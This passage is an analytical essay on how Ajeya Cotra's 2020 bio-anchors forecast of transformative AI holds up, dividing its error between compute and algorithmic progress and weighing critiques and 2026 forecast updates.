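The lower requirement is also the less certain change. Crox concedes that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data, though the result isn't very sensitive to it. Moving from 1% to 10% changes the requirement by a factor of about 35, which growth of 12x a year covers in less than a year and a half. The size of the gap matters more. Crox's conservative scenario widens the gap to eight orders of magnitude, starts from 1%, and puts the requirement at 10³⁵ FLOP, which reverses most of the reduction from Davidson's original.

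### Splitting the shortfall

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6x better every year, while it actually got 10.7x better. The 3.6x looks wrong, because it matches neither forecast and is the same as Alexander's figure for the actual growth in physical compute. Cotra expected spending to grow 1.41x a year after 2025, compute per dollar 1.32x, and algorithmic efficiency 1.41x for the anchors with a two-year halving time, which multiply to 2.6x. The longer halving times give 2.3x or 2.4x, and Crox's figure for Davidson is 2.5x.

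Growth factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the blame is to count doublings per year.

| | Cotra after 2025 | Observed | Shortfall in doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9x (0.90 doublings) | 3.6x (1.85 doublings) | 0.95 |
| Algorithms | 1.4x (0.50 doublings) | 3.0x (1.58 doublings) | 1.08 |
| Effective compute | 2.6x (1.40 doublings) | 10.7x (3.4 doublings) | 2.0 |

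Algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall, and physical compute for the rest. If Cotra had expected 3.6x a year in total, with 1.3x from algorithms, the algorithmic share would be about 77%. Alexander's argument that algorithmic progress was by far the largest error therefore relies partly on the 3.6x figure, which is probably a mistake.

The split also depends on which measurement of algorithmic progress is right. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess, they account for about three quarters of the shortfall. If they improve only 1.6x a year, which is the low estimate for GPT-2 when only FLOP are counted, they account for about a sixth.

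Astral Codex Ten says Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, and attributes part of the compute error to longer training runs, which both forecasters ignored. But Crox puts growth in training spending at 2.5x a year, compared with Cotra's 1.41x, a difference that compounds to about 300-fold in a decade.

Cotra deserves credit for her forecast of physical compute up to 2025. She expected a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year, 4,000 times the size of AlphaStar's in 2019. This implies growth of about 4x a year, slightly more than the 3.6x in Alexander's comparison. The compute levels that Ho and colleagues studied in 2025 go up to the same figure. If she was wrong about physical compute, it was in expecting growth to slow sharply after 2025.

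Nearly all of the forecast's error up to 2025 is in its estimate of algorithmic progress. Threefold progress a year makes algorithms 243 times as efficient after five years, while halving compute requirements every two years makes them 5.7 times as efficient, a difference of a factor of 43. Making up that difference would take about four years at the 2.6x a year Cotra expected.

That error is real but much smaller than twenty years. The rest of the gap between 2052 and today's expectations comes from assumptions about the future, including whether recent growth will continue. Crox doubts it can continue for long, since by about 2030 each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. In the central scenario, growth in physical compute therefore slows from 4x a year to about 2.5x, and algorithmic progress slows from 3x to about 2.25x.

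The two errors may also have a common cause. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, algorithms improve faster because companies put more people and compute into research, not because each unit of research achieves more. This growth in investment also paid for larger training runs. A forecaster who foresaw it might have corrected both inputs, but better studies of algorithmic efficiency alone would have corrected only one.

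### The caps would have hidden the correction

Suppose Cotra had known both growth rates in 2020 and had changed nothing else. The date for her middle hypothesis would hardly have moved.

The medium-horizon crossing stays at about 2044. The cap cancels the effect of the faster algorithms, as before, and the ceiling on spending cancels the effect of the faster growth in physical compute. If the extra growth comes from spending, a training run reaches 1% of US GDP in late 2030 instead of 2042, and after that compute grows only as hardware improves and the economy grows. By 2044 spending has reached the ceiling in both versions and buys the same amount of compute.

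Without the cap, the two faster rates together move the crossing to about 2030, only two years earlier than faster algorithms alone. Alexander is right that correcting algorithmic progress could have brought the forecast close to current expectations, but only if the correction included the cap, which the retrospective doesn't discuss.

The correction would have had more effect on the low anchors. With both faster rates and the caps in place, the short-horizon anchor's median compute requirement becomes affordable in about 2029 instead of 2035. Because that anchor has 20% of the weight, this would have noticeably raised the probability of early dates, but the overall median would still have been well after 2030.

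### Was it an innocent mistake?

Some readers doubt that a single bad estimate explains the forecast. One commenter on the retrospective suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of deceiving anyone.

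Alexander replied that the lack of other studies left Cotra little freedom on this input, and that rounding Hernandez and Brown's result in the other direction would still have given a date far too late. The second point holds up, because with their 16-month halving time and no upward adjustment, the medium-horizon crossing comes in about 2039 if there is no cap, and no earlier than before if there is one.

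But the commenter had a good answer. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster, and she said that most of the changes came from further thought and conversation, not from events. So a reasonable person could have reached an earlier date in 2020 through other inputs. This shows that the late date had more than one source, but not that social pressure influenced her.

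### Can a framework be right if its answer is wrong?

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply from February 2026, argues that the framework was unsound, because rough estimates work only when every guess behind them is roughly right. For example, one can estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying and dividing five guesses, such as how often people buy cars and how many salespeople a dealership employs. If each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. But if nobody understands one of the quantities, careful arithmetic with the others doesn't help.

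The essay argues that averaging several anchors doesn't solve the problem either, because averaging helps only if the process that produced the anchors was reliable. Its main example is the evolution anchor, where more than 90% of the computation takes place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems surely have little bearing on how human intelligence evolved. The essay takes this as a sign that the whole exercise had become disconnected from reality.

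Alexander defends bio anchors by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* compares this to an economist who includes both the Second Coming and the arrival of generous aliens in next year's growth forecast, then points out that the two cancel. The cancellation is also incomplete, since the medium-horizon anchor alone gives a median of about 2044 or 2045, seven or eight years before the mixture's median.

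The nematodes are a fair reason to distrust the evolution anchor, but that anchor has only a tenth of the weight. The objection is stronger against the other anchors, since all of them are guesses about a quantity nobody has measured. It is much weaker against the treatment of algorithmic progress, because Cotra could look up past rates and later researchers could check them.

The two sides also disagree about what has driven recent progress. The essay notes that earlier GPT models each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, whereas GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4 (it estimates about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4). It attributes much of the improvement to models that use more computation when they answer a question, and argues that this is just the kind of change Yudkowsky had expected to upset the forecast. *What the hell happened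 with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that a broad index of capabilities rose two to three times faster after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, although other readings of the data show a smaller acceleration.

A commenter who partly defended Cotra replied that the new method had given about two years of progress almost free, but would soon cost more than hiring people, so training compute would matter most in the long run. Later evidence weakens that reply. Wiblin describes an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that as models took on longer tasks, the cost of using them stayed at around 3% of the cost of paying a person.

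This dispute is partly about what counts as algorithmic progress. If someone finds a better way to use a model, so that it can do more with the same training compute, then the training compute needed for that capability has fallen, and Cotra's framework can count this as algorithmic progress. But a forecast that assumed a steady halving time would not have predicted a jump in 2024.

### Kokotajlo's 2030 and Yudkowsky's objection

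Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled in an online discussion that when Cotra's spreadsheet was new, he changed each input to the value he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. He cited this in the model's favour.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion. He asked why, if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. On this view, the spreadsheet does little more than make the forecast look rigorous.

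Kokotajlo answered that he didn't think his intuition had come first. As far as he could tell, working with the model had shifted his expectations, though he found it hard to be sure of the cause. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he used models to express, refine and sometimes change his own.

Another participant compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets. Its original inputs gave between a thousand and a hundred million civilisations, but nobody has found evidence of any besides ours. The natural response is to correct the inputs, because the multiplication has no obvious flaw.

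Yudkowsky's objection is strongest where the inputs are judgment calls. In 2020 most of them were, and two careful people could get dates twenty years apart without either making a mistake the other could point to. Estimates of algorithmic progress now depend less on judgment. They still disagree widely, but almost all of them are faster than Cotra's, so someone who insisted on a three-year halving time today would have to explain why they are wrong. Estimates of the compute requirement haven't become less dependent on judgment in the same way. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* says that Kokotajlo's main change in his later work was to replace the anchors with his own estimate of the compute AGI would take, which it describes as the hard part of the problem.

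Commentators also disagree about how much to rely on a weak argument when it is the best available. A defender of Cotra's model called it the worst way to predict AI timelines except for all the others, and praised Open Philanthropy for acting between 2016 and 2020 on a real chance of AGI within two decades, when few people took that possibility seriously. A critic replied that weak arguments exist for almost any date, so finding one should hardly change anyone's mind. Both can be right, because funding work on AI risk required only a modest probability of early arrival, and the 2020 model gave one even though it assumed slow algorithmic progress.

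### Judging a forecast before the event

All of these verdicts compare the forecast with what people now expect, because transformative AI as Cotra defines it has not arrived. It would make the world economy double every two and a half years. Expectations, including Cotra's own, have changed a lot since the forecast.

In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025 and published in February 2026, Cotra said AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top experts, according to a summary of her forecasts for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

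Some of those forecasts were soon out of date. She had expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She still thought full automation of AI research was much more likely in the following three to five years than in 2026, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out. She reasoned from which tasks AI systems could do rather than from brains, halving times or the price of compute.

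Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. In July 2026 Wiblin said that the year's evidence had shortened his timelines by about one year, which made 2028 plausible for the same milestone, but he thought progress could still take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knew how much training on tasks with checkable answers would improve performance on messier work, and a shortage of compute for experiments might slow research even after it was automated.

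These forecasts are about different events, namely automating AI research, transforming the economy, and being able to afford the training run for transformative AI, which is the event in Cotra's model. Current expectations could also turn out to be too early, and hardly anyone would then say the 2052 forecast failed because it assumed algorithms would improve too slowly.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accuses Open Philanthropy of having had bad AI timelines. One reply questions whether Cotra's dates have aged worse than his. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and the reply guesses that Cotra's 2020 median for AI capable of doing so would have been about 2056. If those are the dates to compare, Yudkowsky's will be closer only if AI with that ability arrives before the midpoint, 2043. But the bet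 is a poor record of his views, since Astral Codex Ten says he did not offer it entirely seriously.

Comparing medians also exaggerates how much one outcome can reveal. Cotra's model gave a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031. If another forecaster had given 40%, neither result would settle whose method was better. If transformative AI arrives by then, the other forecaster will have given that outcome four times as much probability as Cotra did. If it doesn't, Cotra will have given the outcome 1.5 times as much probability as the other forecaster (90% compared with 60%).

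An early arrival alone would not show which input was wrong. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030 and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, or about 59,000-fold in total. If the training run used 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as it would if Cotra's 2025 figure grew 3.6x a year, it would be equivalent to 1.4 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is about half the medium-horizon median, so her estimate of the requirement would look good and her algorithmic assumptions would be the obvious mistake. If the run used only 10²⁸ FLOP, it would be equivalent to 6 × 10³² FLOP, a fiftieth of that median, and her estimate of the requirement would have been too high as well.
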